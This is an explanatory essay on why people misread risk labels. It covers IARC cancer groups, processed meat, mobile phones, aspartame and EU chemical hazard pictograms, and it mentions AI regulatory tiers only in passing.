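# How the public and policymakers misread regulatory labels for AI systems

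## What does a risk label measure, and what do readers take it to mean?

A risk label is a category, mark, grade or warning that a government, company or outside rater gives a product or substance because of the harm it might do. Examples include carcinogen classes, the symbols on drain cleaner and the letter grades on some food packets. Most of these labels measure something other than how dangerous a thing is, though people have often read them that way.

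In October 2015, the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the cancer research arm of the World Health Organization, put processed meat in Group 1, "carcinogenic to humans", which already included tobacco smoking. One headline, which the trade publication FoodBev later quoted as a misrepresentation, read "processed meats rank alongside smoking as cancer causes". IARC researcher Dana Loomis told Euronews (2015) that the groups reflect the strength of the scientific evidence and that the risk from tobacco is far larger than the risk from meat.

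The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems into legal tiers, AI companies assign safety levels to their own models, and outside raters issue grades and certification marks. Few of these labels indicate how likely a system is to hurt anyone. The terms used to work out what they do indicate come largely from cancer research.

### Hazard, exposure and risk

A hazard is something that can cause harm under some circumstances. Exposure is how much of it reaches a person, how often and for how long. Risk is how likely and how severe the harm is at the exposure that actually occurs. *Bacon, sandwich ham and salami* (Patrick and Johnson, 2019), written for the charity Cancer Research UK, illustrates the difference with banana skins and cars. Both definitely cause accidents, so a system that only identifies hazards would put them in the same category, even though cars hurt far more people, and more severely.

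*The hazards of hazard identification in environmental epidemiology* (Saracci, 2017) defines a hazard as an exposure that carries a non-zero risk of some harm in any circumstances. An exposure is therefore either a hazard or not, while risk varies in size. Saracci, an epidemiologist, adds that in his experience both lay people and scientists from different disciplines confuse the two words. IARC's own usage has not helped. From the 1970s, the title of its series of evaluations, the *Monographs*, referred to carcinogenic "risk" or "risks", and the agency changed the word to "hazards" only in 2019.

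IARC labels a hazard even when the risk may be tiny, because exposure may be widespread at low levels and because nobody knows how high it is in many populations, according to the preamble that governs the series (IARC, 2019). An accident can also expose people to far more of a substance than anyone planned for.

Strength of evidence, a third measure, is how sure assessors are that a hazard exists, whatever its size. It is easy to confuse with risk because both can be expressed as probabilities. An example from Saracci separates them, though he devised it to show how much prior beliefs matter. Suppose three good studies all find 50% more lung cancer among people exposed to a new molecule, and that 80% of carcinogens and 10% of harmless agents would produce such a set of results. A researcher who began by giving the molecule a 20% chance of being a carcinogen should now put the odds at 2 to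 1 that it is one. A colleague who began at 5% should still think it slightly more than 2 to 1 that it is harmless.

The probability that a molecule causes cancer is separate from the number of people it would make ill. If one person in 200 would get lung cancer anyway, a 50% increase in risk means one more case for every 400 people exposed. A researcher can therefore believe, without contradiction, that the molecule probably causes cancer and that it almost certainly won't give cancer to any particular person exposed to it. The phrase "probably carcinogenic" expresses the first belief, but people can easily take it to mean that exposure will probably give them cancer.

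### Where in a risk assessment the label appears

The US National Research Council divided risk assessment into four steps, which *The Science and Practice of Carcinogen Identification and Evaluation* (Cogliano, Baan and colleagues, 2004) describes. Processed meat can illustrate all four.

1. *Hazard identification* determines whether exposure to an agent has a link to some harm. In 2015 a working group of 22 experts considered more than 800 studies on red and processed meat. It judged the human evidence sufficient to conclude that processed meat causes colorectal (bowel) cancer.
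2. *Dose–response assessment* describes how the frequency of the harm changes with the dose. Chan, Lau and colleagues (2011), in *Red and Processed Meat and Colorectal Cancer Incidence*, pooled studies that had followed people over time. For each extra 50 g of processed meat a day, the risk of bowel cancer was 18% higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 10% to 28%.
3. *Exposure assessment* establishes how much people actually encounter. One global estimate, which Ren, Ablimit and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive evaluation of epidemiological evidence on processed meat intake*, cite, put average consumption at 17 g a day in 2018. In 32 of the 185 countries the average was at least 50 g.
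4. *Risk characterisation* combines the other three into a statement of how much harm to expect in a given population, and how uncertain that figure is.

IARC's label comes from the first step. Its working groups may use a dose–response curve within the range of the data, but under the preamble, extrapolating to lower exposures is outside their remit. The 18% figure appeared in print in 2011, and IARC (2015), the press release announcing the new classification, gave the same figure. In October 2015 the working group added a formal judgement of certainty, but the food had not become more dangerous.

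Risk management follows the four steps. At this stage, governments weigh the assessment against economic, social and political concerns and decide what to do. IARC leaves this to others and makes no recommendations on regulation. A legal tier belongs to risk management because it records a decision about how to treat something. The class therefore comes before risk characterisation, the step closest to what a worried reader wants to know, and the tier comes after it.

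### What a label may encode

Labels encode at least four different things, and the wording on the label often gives little clue as to which.

The IARC groups indicate how strong the evidence is that an agent causes cancer. Group 1 normally requires sufficient evidence of cancer in humans. Group 2A, "probably carcinogenic", generally requires two of three findings: limited evidence in humans, sufficient evidence in laboratory animals, and strong evidence that the agent behaves in the body as known carcinogens do. At least one of the two must involve exposed people or human cells or tissues. Group 2B, "possibly carcinogenic", generally requires one of the three. Everything else usually goes into Group 3, "not classifiable".

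IARC applied its rules on 4 December 2026, when it put cannabis smoking in Group 2A. *Cannabis smoking probably causes cancer, WHO research agency says* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the experts had limited evidence of a link to testicular cancer in people and strong evidence that the smoke triggers biological changes associated with cancer. Two of three kinds of finding, one of them in humans, are enough for a 2A classification. IARC did not base the classification on an estimate of how many smokers would fall ill.

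The groups are ordered by certainty, but the steps between them are not a fixed size and can't be expressed as numbers. A second line of evidence separates 2B from 2A, while better human data usually separates 2A from Group 1. An agent can also move from 2B to Group 1 because more studies have come in, even if the estimate of its effect hasn't changed.

A single group can therefore include very unequal risks. *Establishing environmental causes of childhood cancer* reports 135 agents in Group 1. Among them, the risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman (2016) lists arsenic, asbestos and tobacco alongside alcohol, cabinetmaking and sunshine.

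Even as a measure of certainty, a label depends on the scale behind it. Ren and colleagues used GRADE, a system developed around reviews of medical treatments, and rated the certainty of the link between processed meat and bowel cancer as "low". IARC calls the evidence for the same link "sufficient". Both teams relied on much the same kind of research, mostly long-running observational studies, because a randomised trial of processed meat and cancer is hardly feasible. Reviewers of treatments usually rank randomised trials highest, which probably accounts for much of the disagreement. A shopper who saw both words would have no way of knowing this.

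**Capacity to harm** is the harm a thing could do, regardless of how likely that harm is. A skull or flame on a bottle of household chemicals shows this capacity. The symbol is the same whether the bottle is in a locked store or under the kitchen sink, although the risk to a toddler is higher under the sink.

Some labels determine which legal rules apply. California's Proposition 65, a 1986 ballot initiative, requires the state to list chemicals "known to the state to cause cancer", and the law exists partly to inform people of exposures to them. A chemical can be listed because a committee of scientists finds that it clearly causes cancer, or because one of several authoritative bodies has identified it as a cause. Cogliano and colleagues name IARC as one of those bodies. Through this second route, a judgement about evidence places a chemical in a legal category that carries duties, and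 no one has to estimate the size of the risk. The tiers of the EU AI Act also determine which rules apply.

A letter grade or score usually conveys how a product ranks against others. The grade depends on which products are being compared and what the rater chose to count, so the best product in a bad class can earn an A.

People who read a label mostly want to know how likely the product is to hurt them. Answering that takes a dose–response curve, the reader's own exposure and the chance of the same harm without the product, and none of the four kinds of label provides all three. There is some reason to read a Group 1 label as a sign of great danger. Cogliano and colleagues point out that studies of people often miss a carcinogen unless the risk is high or the cancer is unusual. A large effect also makes a causal link more believable, so large risks tend to be established first. That reading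 of the label fails when studies become large enough to detect small effects, as happened with meat.

### Processed meat and smoking, per 100 people

The 18% is a relative increase, so it means little without the baseline risk. The University of Oxford's *Moderate meat eaters at risk of bowel cancer* gives the lifetime risk of bowel cancer in the UK, for people born after 1960, as 1 in 15 for men and 1 in 18 for women, or about 6 in 100 overall. The Conversation's *Confused about your cancer risk from eating meat*, drawing on Cancer Research UK, gives a risk of about 5.6 in 100 for people who eat the least processed meat. An 18% increase would raise that to 6.6 in 100. On this estimate, eating an extra 50 g of processed meat every day, a couple of rashers of bacon, would add one case of bowel cancer for every 100 people over a lifetime.

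This estimate is rough because it assumes that the same ratio holds throughout life and that people who eat a lot of bacon don't differ in other important ways from those who eat little. The confidence interval in Chan and colleagues' analysis would put it between about 0.6 and 1.6 extra cases. *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk* describes a more conservative analysis that found a 7% increase at intakes up to 57 g a day, which would mean about 0.4 extra cases. All of these figures are above zero but far below the figure for smoking.

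For smoking, the baseline risk is much lower and the multiplier much larger. In *Relationship of tobacco smoking to cause-specific mortality*, an Australian study of 178,169 people, current smokers were about 18 times as likely to die of lung cancer as people who had never smoked. *The cumulative risk of lung cancer among current, ex- and never-smokers* gives the absolute risks for European men. By the age of 75, between 0.2% and 0.6% of those who had never smoked would get lung cancer, compared with 13.8% of current smokers in Italy, 14.3% in Germany and 15.7% in the UK.

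| | Processed meat, 50 g more a day | Cigarette smoking |
|---|---|---|
| IARC group | 1 | 1 |
| Cancer | Bowel | Lung |
| Relative risk | 1.18 | About 18 (deaths) |
| Cases per 100 people without the exposure | About 5.6 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Cases per 100 people with it | About 6.6 | About 14 to 16 |
| Extra cases per 100 | About 1 | About 13 to 16 |

The columns are not perfectly comparable, because the bowel figures cover a lifetime and both sexes, while the lung figures cover only men up to age 75. The table also understates the harm from smoking, which causes several other cancers as well as heart and lung disease.

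One extra case per 100 people is a small risk for an individual, and Kurt Straif, who headed the *Monographs* programme, called it small in the 2015 press release. He also said that the worldwide effect mattered for public health because so many people eat processed meat. A health ministry responsible for tens of millions of people therefore has good reason to act on the label, even though the label should not frighten any one of them very much.

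### Three ways to misread a label

The *odds misreading* treats a category as a measure of how likely or how large the harm is. For example, someone might say, "Bacon is in the same group as cigarettes, so a bacon sandwich is as bad for you as a smoke." People make the same mistake when they assume that a Group 2A agent must do less damage than a Group 1 agent.

The *missing-label inference* is the conclusion people draw about a product because it carries no label. For example, IARC's cannabis decision of December 2026 covered smoked cannabis but not vapes, oils and extracts that involve no burning. A user might conclude that vaping is safe, although the experts had not assessed it. IARC's preamble also warns that Group 3, which covers agents that were assessed but could not be classified, is not a finding of safety and often means that the research has large gaps. The 2019 preamble no longer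 includes Group 4, "probably not carcinogenic to humans", but experts may add a sentence describing an agent as well studied and without evidence of carcinogenic activity.

The *approval misreading* is the mistake of treating a mark or a tier as an official finding that a product is safe or good. Trulieve, an American cannabis company, answered the IARC decision by pointing out that Florida's health department oversees its medical marijuana production. A customer who concluded from this that the state had found the product safe to smoke would be making this mistake, because a state can oversee a producer without judging what smoking its product does to the body.

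## How did cancer-hazard categories come to be read as the odds of getting cancer?

IARC labels two of its groups "probably" and "possibly" carcinogenic. In everyday speech these words describe chance, but IARC uses them to grade evidence. Newspaper readers had no particular reason to know that, and IARC's announcements did not always explain it.

### How a working group reaches a classification

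The experts who classify an agent review four kinds of information: how people come into contact with it, cancer in people, cancer in laboratory animals, and mechanisms, meaning what the agent does to cells and tissues. Pearce, Blair and colleagues (2015) explain in *IARC Monographs* that the experts formally grade only the last three and use the exposure data to help judge the quality of the human studies. A substance that reaches a few hundred factory workers can therefore end up in the same group as one that reaches everybody.

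IARC grades evidence using a small fixed vocabulary defined in its preamble. Evidence from people is "sufficient" when the experts can rule out chance, bias and confounding with reasonable confidence. (Confounding occurs when something associated with the exposure is the real cause, such as smoking among heavy drinkers.) Evidence is "limited" when a causal explanation is credible but the experts can't rule those things out, and "inadequate" when the studies are poor, contradictory or missing. Evidence from animals normally counts as sufficient if the agent causes malignant tumours in two species, or in two independent studies of one species. Evidence about mechanisms can be "strong", and IARC notes that this word has nothing to do with potency. "Limited" could use a similar note, because someone who reads that there is "limited evidence of cancer in humans" may well conclude that the danger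 is limited.

A table converts the grades into a group. An agent usually enters Group 1 on sufficient human evidence, Group 2A on two findings out of three, and Group 2B on one. It can also enter Group 1 without sufficient human evidence if it causes cancer in animals and studies of exposed people give strong evidence that it behaves as known carcinogens do. It can enter Group 2A because it belongs to a class of agents that already has a member in Group 1 or 2A. An agent that causes tumours in animals only through a mechanism that does not operate in people goes into Group 3. In exceptional cases, a working group may depart from the table if it explains why.

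### What "probably" and "possibly" mean

According to the preamble to the IARC Monographs, the terms "probably carcinogenic" and "possibly carcinogenic" "have no quantitative significance". "Probably" only indicates stronger evidence than "possibly". In everyday speech, "it will probably rain" means that rain is more likely than not, but IARC does not claim that a Group 2A ("probably carcinogenic") agent is more likely than not to be carcinogenic.

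"Possibly" is vaguer still, because IARC can place agents in Group 2B on quite different evidence. IARC gave two examples in a 2015 Q&A. Radiofrequency fields, the radiation that mobile phones emit, had some inconclusive evidence from both people and animals. Aloe vera leaf extract had caused cancer in rats, but nobody had studied it in people. A reader can't tell from the label whether studies in people found some evidence of cancer or were never done.

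In the same document, IARC clearly warned against comparing agents within a group, with smoking and air pollution as one of its examples. But IARC also wrote that it "classifies carcinogens in five categories", the last of which was then "probably not carcinogenic to humans". Taken literally, that wording counted an agent as a carcinogen even when experts had judged that it probably wasn't one.

People can misread words about likelihood even when the words have official definitions. The German health agency had defined "rarely", "occasionally" and "frequently" numerically, but lay people gave the words different numbers, according to research by Fischer and Jungermann cited in *Effects of communicating uncertainty descriptions in hazard identification* (Wiedemann, Boerner and Freudenstein, 2021). IARC has no numerical definitions for "probably" and "possibly".

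### Mobile phones, 2011

In May 2011, an IARC working group of 31 experts put radiofrequency fields in Group 2B, "possibly carcinogenic to humans". IARC said in its press release that the decision was based on an increased risk of glioma, a malignant brain cancer, associated with wireless phone use. It had not estimated the size of the risk, but it mentioned one study of phone use up to 2004 that found a 40% higher risk of glioma among the heaviest users, who had used their phones for 30 minutes a day over ten years. So the public got the word "possibly" and a percentage, but no indication of how common glioma is.

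Peter Wiedemann and two colleagues tested how readers understood this. EMF Refugee's *Comments on "Do people understand IARC's 2B categorization of RF fields"* (2014), a post on an unsigned campaigning blog, reprints much of their paper. In April 2012 the researchers invited all 27,000 students of the University of Innsbruck in Austria to take a 13-question online survey, and 2,013 did. The students read the key passage of the press release. One question was how many additional cases a 40% increase in risk meant, and the choices were 1 in 4, 4 in 10, 4 in 100, 1 in 40 and "a number >0".

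Most students chose 4 in 10. Only about 10% chose the last answer, which the researchers counted as correct because the release gave no baseline from which to work out a figure. The researchers then supplied a baseline of about 4.7 glioma cases per 100,000 adults each year, at which a 40% increase would mean 1.9 more cases. If that difference persisted through fifty years of adult life, it would come to roughly one extra case per thousand heavy users, compared with 400 per thousand for the students' most common answer.

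The 10% figure probably understates how well the students understood the risk, because "a number >0" is an odd thing to tick in a multiple-choice test and every other option was far too high. The popularity of 4 in 10 is stronger evidence of misreading, since most students treated a relative increase as a share of people even though three smaller fractions were on offer. The researchers also concluded that most participants had misunderstood the phrase "possibly carcinogenic". The participants were volunteers at a single university, so they are a poor sample of the public, but there is little reason to think that people without a university education would have done better.

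Wiedemann and his colleagues also questioned the classification itself, arguing that some members of the working group had assessed their own studies and that IARC should look for experts from outside the field. They pointed out that Interphone, a 13-country study on which the working group had relied heavily, had found no increase in glioma overall, and that its researchers had thought bias and error too great to read the result for the heaviest users as causal. EMF Refugee called the paper a polemic meant to undermine the working group and wondered whether Wiedemann and his colleagues had disclosed all their conflicts of interest. Critics of research on phones and health often suspect ties to the telecoms industry, but the post documents no payments. The paper's own declaration mentions only that Wiedemann founded a forum on electromagnetic fields run by the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology.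 The complaint bears much more on the dispute over phones and cancer than on the survey, and the blogger concedes that most lay people don't understand "possibly carcinogenic" or "40% risk increase".

### Processed meat, 2015

The confusion over processed meat came from comparing it with other members of Group 1. The headline ranking meat "alongside smoking" presented the group as a ranking by danger. Hackwill's *IARC risks confusion with report on cancer-causing meats*, the Euronews article that carried Dana Loomis's correction, reported accusations that IARC had misled the public by classifying meat alongside tobacco and asbestos. The North American Meat Institute, a trade body, pointed out that IARC had also linked sunshine, wine, coffee, grilled food and night work to cancer.

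The writer of the alarmed headline inferred that meat must be very dangerous because cigarettes are, while the trade body, in its reply, invited people to infer that it can't be very dangerous because sunshine isn't. Both inferences fail because being in the same group doesn't show how two risks compare in size.

Kurt Straif of IARC offered a better comparison in the same article. The risk of bowel cancer rose by about 17% for every 50 g of processed meat eaten a day, and by about 17% for every 100 g of red meat. Gram for gram, the estimated increase was about twice as large for processed meat, but the experts put red meat in a separate group, Group 2A, because the evidence that it caused the cancer was weaker.

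People who try to correct the misreading can also mix up the terms "hazard" and "risk". Science Media Centre Spain's *Eating bacon causes cancer, according to the WHO*, a guide for journalists, takes its title from the kind of headline it warns about. That headline is true but doesn't say how much bacon or how much cancer. The guide explains IARC's groups correctly, but it describes the agency's job as "risk identification", corrects this to the identification of hazards, and a few paragraphs later goes back to "risk identification".

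### Does it help to explain the difference?

If people mistake a hazard identification for a risk assessment, the obvious remedy is to tell them which one they are reading. Freudenstein, Croft and colleagues (2020) tested this in an online experiment, reported in *Framing effects in risk communication messages*. One group read IARC's original press release on mobile phones. A second group read it with added passages presenting it as a risk assessment, and a third with added passages presenting it as a hazard identification.

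Fewer people in the group given the hazard passages believed that they had read a risk assessment. The risk passages did not increase the number who believed this, perhaps because the original already gave many readers that impression. But the three groups did not differ in how risky they thought phones were.

Whichever version they had read, participants who believed that IARC had carried out a hazard identification rated the risk lower and were less convinced that phones cause cancer. Freudenstein and colleagues take this as a reason to teach the public the distinction. It might be, but the experiment did not randomly assign that belief. People who already thought phones harmless may have been more likely to see the release as a preliminary finding, in which case teaching the distinction to worried readers would achieve little. The version people read was randomly assigned, so it gives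 better evidence about cause, and it had no effect on perceived risk.

A follow-up study by Freudenstein, Boerner and colleagues, *Effects of generalization descriptions on risk perception*, tested a narrower correction. It randomly assigned 629 people to read an excerpt from the original press release, the same excerpt with an explanation, or a rewritten text. The explanation and the rewritten text both stressed that the possible cancer risk concerned only mobile phones. Participants rated, before and after reading, the risk from phones and similar devices, from base stations (the masts that connect phone calls) and from high-voltage power lines.

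Perceived risk rose in all three groups and for every source, including the power lines, and the two clearer texts did no better than the original. Readers who strongly believed that a risk from one radiation source carries over to others gave higher risk ratings to everything except phones. Every group read about phones and cancer, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the label from the effect of raising the subject or of answering the same questions twice. Even so, a "possibly carcinogenic" label for one technology seems able to make people more nervous about related technologies, and a sentence restricting the label to that technology did not prevent this.

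In experiments from 2021, Wiedemann and colleagues tested how people respond to expressed uncertainty. Students at three German universities read short texts based on real statements by health and radiation authorities, then answered questions on seven-point scales. Each experiment had four versions, which varied whether the text expressed uncertainty and whether it explained the source of that uncertainty.

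In the first experiment, 109 students read either that phone radiation can cause headaches or that this was likely but not proven. Perceived risk did not differ significantly between the two groups, though the second wording should worry a careful reader a little less because the harm might not exist. With that wording, the clarity rating fell from about 5.9 to about 4.7, and doubts about the experts' competence rose from about 4 to about 4.9. The students seem to have read "likely" partly as a reflection on the people who wrote it. Explaining that the doubt came from gaps in knowledge did not reverse these effects.

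With only about 27 students per version, the experiment could easily have missed a modest change in perceived risk, and the average did drop slightly. The text was also about headaches, and the researchers acknowledge that one about brain cancer might have given different results. They also acknowledge that their wording may have nudged students to blame the experts for not knowing enough.

The second experiment, with 113 students, expressed uncertainty in numbers instead of words. Some students read that magnetic fields from power lines might account for 2,400 cases of childhood leukaemia a year worldwide, and others read that the figure was between 100 and 2,400. The range had no significant effect on any measure, including trust in the experts, whereas verbal uncertainty in the first experiment had reduced the experts' credibility. The two experiments also covered different topics, so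 they are not a clean comparison of words and numbers.

### Should the categories go?

These experiments vary only the explanation of the scheme, but some toxicologists think the scheme itself is at fault. Boobis, Cohen and colleagues (2016) argue in *Classification schemes for carcinogenicity based on hazard-identification have become outmoded* that IARC's groups, and the similar categories in the United Nations system for labelling chemicals, are left over from a 1970s idea that substances divide neatly into carcinogens and non-carcinogens. Scientists hoped to find the carcinogens and get rid of them.

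Animal testing undermined the idea. Laboratories gave rodents the highest dose they could tolerate for most of their lives, and about half of the chemicals tested, including natural ones, increased tumours. It is unlikely that half of all chemicals cause cancer in people at the doses they encounter. Some cause tumours only because a very high dose damages tissue, which then has to keep repairing itself, and they don't cause tumours below some threshold. Others act through biological mechanisms that rats have and people don't. IARC can discount tumours caused by these rat-specific mechanisms, but it can still place a chemical that causes tumours only at very high doses in the same category as one that damages DNA directly.

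Substances in the same category can cause cancer at doses that differ by a factor of ten million. Processed meat shares Group 1 with sulphur mustard, the chemical weapon, and Boobis and colleagues point out the absurdity of giving people the same advice about both. They also fear that if the top category grows too large, people will stop respecting it and handle its truly dangerous members carelessly. They would rather have assessors study dose and mechanism before anyone applies a label. The US Environmental Protection Agency can already call a chemical "likely to be carcinogenic" above a certain dose and "not likely" below it.

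Douglas Wolf, one of the ten authors, worked for the pesticide maker Syngenta, and one of the paper's complaints was that IARC's classification of the weedkiller glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic" conflicted with regulators' reviews, which found it unlikely to cause cancer. Other authors had retired from the Environmental Protection Agency, and the authors declared no specific funding for the paper. Their toxicology is fairly conventional. Their evidence that the public misreads the categories is weaker, since it consists mostly of headlines and of explanations that charities and agencies had to issue. The Innsbruck survey and the press-release experiments support the claim that people misread the categories. They don't show that the paper's proposed change would fix this, and readers could misunderstand "likely" in the American scheme just as they do "probably".

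In February 2015, before that paper appeared, Pearce and colleagues, a group of 124 scientists, many of whom had served on IARC working groups, defended the agency against a different charge, that its experts were biased towards finding carcinogens. Their main evidence was that, of the 970 agents IARC had considered over four decades, 12% were in Group 1 ("carcinogenic"), 7% in Group 2A ("probably carcinogenic"), 29% in Group 2B and 52% in Group 3. Fewer than one in five were in the first two groups, even though IARC picks agents that are already suspected of causing cancer. They added that no working group had ever reversed another's Group 1 decision.

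The count is reasonably good evidence against the accusation of bias, but it is less reassuring about how the public will read the results. Group 3 is not a finding of safety, and only one agent had ever been placed in Group 4, "probably not carcinogenic". To a newspaper reader who hears only about the positive findings, almost everything on the list would look suspect.

Food Packaging Forum's *IARC replies to critiques* summarises a February 2017 letter to Boobis from Dana Loomis and colleagues at IARC. They wrote that the critics had confused the scientific evaluation of hazards with the "broader socio-political process of risk management". They argued that studies of people already measure real exposures, so the groups are not judgements about what a chemical might do in theory. They considered it a political position to insist on a full risk assessment before anyone acts. Boobis and his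 co-authors answered that IARC's process had encouraged governments to go straight from hazard identification to regulation. They allowed that the scheme might have some value for poorly tested chemicals and lifestyle factors, but not for well-studied products that need official approval. The Food Packaging Forum noted that they did not explain who would decide which chemicals were well studied.

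ChemSec, an environmental organisation, sides with IARC in the wider argument. According to the Food Packaging Forum, ChemSec warns that calls for more data can delay decisions and that the outcome of a risk assessment depends on the data used. That worry is reasonable when the company selling a chemical also supplies the studies. The dispute continues. Schachtman (2026), a monograph from the Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business legal group in the United States, opens with a part on "semantic confusion" in IARC's groups.

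Both sides agree that the groups don't measure risk, but they disagree about who has to deal with the consequences when people assume the groups do. IARC says it does the first step, identifying hazards, and others do the rest. That division of labour is defensible among agencies, but it works poorly for the public if the first step is announced at a press conference and the later ones appear years afterwards or not at all.

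### Aspartame, 2023

In July 2023 the World Health Organization (WHO) published a hazard assessment and a risk assessment of the sweetener aspartame together. IARC and JECFA's *Aspartame hazard and risk assessment results released* covers their separate reviews. IARC put aspartame in Group 2B because of limited evidence linking it to a type of liver cancer. JECFA, the joint expert committee on food additives of the WHO and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, kept the acceptable daily intake at up to 40 mg per kilogram of body weight.

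The release expressed the limit in cans of diet drink. An adult weighing 70 kg can consume 2,800 mg of aspartame a day, and a can contains 200 or 300 mg, so that person would have to drink more than 9 to 14 cans a day to exceed the limit, assuming no aspartame from other food. The 2011 release on phones gave readers no such amount to compare with their own habits. The aspartame release also warned that IARC's groups "do not reflect the risk of developing cancer at a given exposure level".

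It still described Group 2B as the "third highest level out of 4 levels", which is accurate but sounds like a ranking of danger. The two committees also described the evidence differently. IARC called the evidence of cancer in people "limited", a term it uses to mean that a causal link is credible, while JECFA found the evidence of an association "not convincing". A reader could reasonably think that the committees disagreed, and to some extent they did, because JECFA was commenting on whether aspartame causes cancer at all as well as on how much is safe.

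The earlier experiments suggest some caution about what the pairing could achieve. Explaining the word "hazard" had not changed how risky people thought phones were. In the third experiment by Wiedemann and colleagues, 122 students read that exposure limits for phones protect against proven risks, and half of them also read that nobody could be certain about long-term harm. The added doubt raised fear but did not reduce trust in the limits. In the aspartame release, a WHO official similarly reassured people about common doses and then called for "more and better studies". But the experiment gave the students no equivalent of the 14 cans, which may be the most useful part of the release.

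### What Swedes believed nine months later

A Swedish survey with a broader purpose gives some indication of public opinion after the release. *Mind the uncertainties* (Brynskog, Hultstrand and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers that 1,520 adults gave in April 2024. The respondents came from a randomly recruited online panel, and the researchers weighted the results to match the Swedish population. Respondents were asked whether each factor on a list increases the risk of cancer, and could answer "yes", "no" or "do not know". The study covers twelve factors for which the researchers judged the evidence to be limited or inconclusive.

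Majorities answered "yes" for snus, a moist tobacco held under the lip (76%), e-cigarettes (67.1%), food additives (63%), stress (50.7%) and burnt food (50.4%). Brynskog and colleagues give a related IARC classification for several factors, which allows a rough comparison.

| Factor in the survey | Answered "yes" | Related IARC classification |
|---|---|---|
| Burnt food | 50.4% | Acrylamide, which forms in starchy food at high heat: 2A |
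| Artificial sweeteners | 45.3% | Aspartame: 2B |
| Sleep deprivation | 30.3% | Night shift work: 2A |
| Mobile phone use | 17.4% | Radiofrequency fields: 2B |
| Coffee | 5.5% | Coffee drinking: 3 |

Belief does not follow the groups closely. Sweeteners and phones have the same classification, but more than twice as many people suspected sweeteners, and another 24.2% did not know whether sweeteners raise the risk of cancer. The difference might reflect the aspartame news of the previous summer or an older distrust of artificial food, but there is no way to tell without a survey from before July 2023. People with a college or university education were more likely to believe that burnt food raises the risk of cancer (56.2%, compared with 46.7% of the rest).

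The researchers did not show anyone an IARC group or ask what "possibly carcinogenic" means, so the survey can't show whether the categories caused any of these beliefs. They also asked whether each factor raises the risk, not by how much, so they did not test whether people read the categories as odds. Some "yes" answers aren't mistakes, since food agencies do advise people to limit burnt food. Someone who understood the aspartame decision, and thought that sweeteners might cause cancer but that the evidence was weak, could answer only "yes", "no" or "do not know".

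## What do people conclude from chemical hazard symbols and Proposition 65 warnings?

Most people come across IARC's groups only in the news, but many keep products with chemical hazard symbols at home. In the European Union, the symbols follow a 2008 regulation on classification, labelling and packaging (CLP), which applies a United Nations labelling system. California's Proposition 65 warnings appear on products and on the walls of parking garages and restaurants.

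### How a product gets its symbol

Under CLP, a company classifies a product by the harm it could do to people, materials or the environment. The classification determines four parts of the label, which the European Commission's *Communication on the safe use of chemicals* (2012) describes. A pictogram, a black symbol inside a red diamond, shows the type of hazard. A signal word, "Danger" or "Warning", shows its severity. One set of standard phrases describes the hazard, and another advises precautions.

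A mixture's hazard classification depends partly on its strength, because a diluted ingredient may fall below the limit at which a hazard class applies. The classification does not account for how much of the product people use, how often they use it, or how likely they are to get it in their eyes.

Very different products can share a symbol. The corrosion pictogram appears on products that burn skin or can seriously damage the eyes, so a washing-up liquid may carry the same picture as a drain cleaner. Both would also carry the word "Danger", because the signal word depends on how severe the injury could be, not how likely it is. The serious health hazard pictogram covers both chemicals that cause cancer and chemicals that trigger asthma.

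### Which symbols Europeans understand

The European Commission's *Chemical safety* (2017) reports the results of a Eurobarometer survey, part of the EU's regular opinion polling. In late 2016, interviewers visited 27,929 people at home across the EU's 28 member states and showed them four pictograms. People said whether they had seen each symbol before and then chose its meaning from a list.

| Pictogram | Meaning counted as correct | Had seen it | Chose a correct meaning |
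|---|---|---|---|
| Flame | Flammable | 92% | 96% |
| Exclamation mark | Skin irritant | 63% | 17% |
| Dead tree and fish | Environmental hazard | 47% | 83% |
| Figure with a burst on the chest | Causes cancer, or asthma and similar reactions | 20% | 69% |

Familiarity with a symbol had little to do with understanding it. Far more people understood the dead fish symbol than remembered seeing it, presumably because its meaning is easy to guess. The exclamation mark is familiar from road signs, but nothing about it suggests skin irritation, and 31% thought it meant an environmental hazard.

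The results also depend heavily on how the interviewer asks. In an earlier Eurobarometer survey of 26,574 people in 2010, only 12% understood the serious health hazard symbol, 11% the exclamation mark and 33% the skull and crossbones, according to the Commission's 2012 report. Its 2017 report gives a much higher figure for the serious health hazard symbol in the same survey, with 44% choosing asthma and 19% choosing cancer, or 63% in all. This is probably because the 2012 figure comes from people who had to explain the symbol unaided, as that report describes, and the 2017 figure from people who picked an answer from a list. People reading a product label have no list to choose from, so 12% is probably closer to real life.

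Between the 2010 and 2016 surveys, understanding of the flame symbol rose from 91% to 96%, and understanding of the dead fish symbol rose from 76% to 83%. Some improvement was likely, since the new symbols had only just begun to appear in shops in 2010. But people could give several answers in 2016 and only one in 2010, which made it easier to include a correct answer in 2016.

All these questions were about the type of harm. Someone could identify every pictogram correctly and still think a flame or a dead fish meant that an accident was likely, and the surveys would not have detected that mistake.

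### What people do with the label

Most respondents to the 2016 survey said that when they see such a symbol on an unfamiliar product, they read the safety instructions (57%) or read them and look for more information (19%). Another 10% said they use the product like any other, and 9% volunteered that they would not use it at all. That last answer came from 18% of Germans but only 1% of Swedes and Belgians, although the symbols are the same in all three countries.

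In a 2010 survey, fewer than a third of people said they read the instructions before using household detergents, and they probably overstated how much they read. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), which helps run the EU's chemicals rules, followed up by interviewing more than 240 people in three countries. It found only a weak link between how risky people thought a product was and how carefully they handled it. Most people rely on familiarity and feeling more than on the package, according to ECHA's *Communication on the safe use of chemicals* (2012). Green and white colours, a trusted brand, or a picture of a flower or a child also made a product seem safer than its warning label suggested.

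In 2021 the European Commission ran an online experiment with 4,003 people in Germany, France, Romania and Greece. Participants were randomly assigned to see a laundry detergent or a glue with the current label, a simplified label and a QR code, or no label. According to the Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022), people understood more with either label than with none, and the simplified label did no better than the current one. Average understanding was "generally not good", but people's ratings of the risk were in line with the products' actual dangers.

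That result is the best evidence here that a hazard label doesn't necessarily lead people to exaggerate risk. But the test was fairly easy, because most adults have used detergent and glue and have some idea of their dangers. Because it used only two products, the experiment also couldn't show whether people can tell which of several products with the same symbol is the most dangerous.

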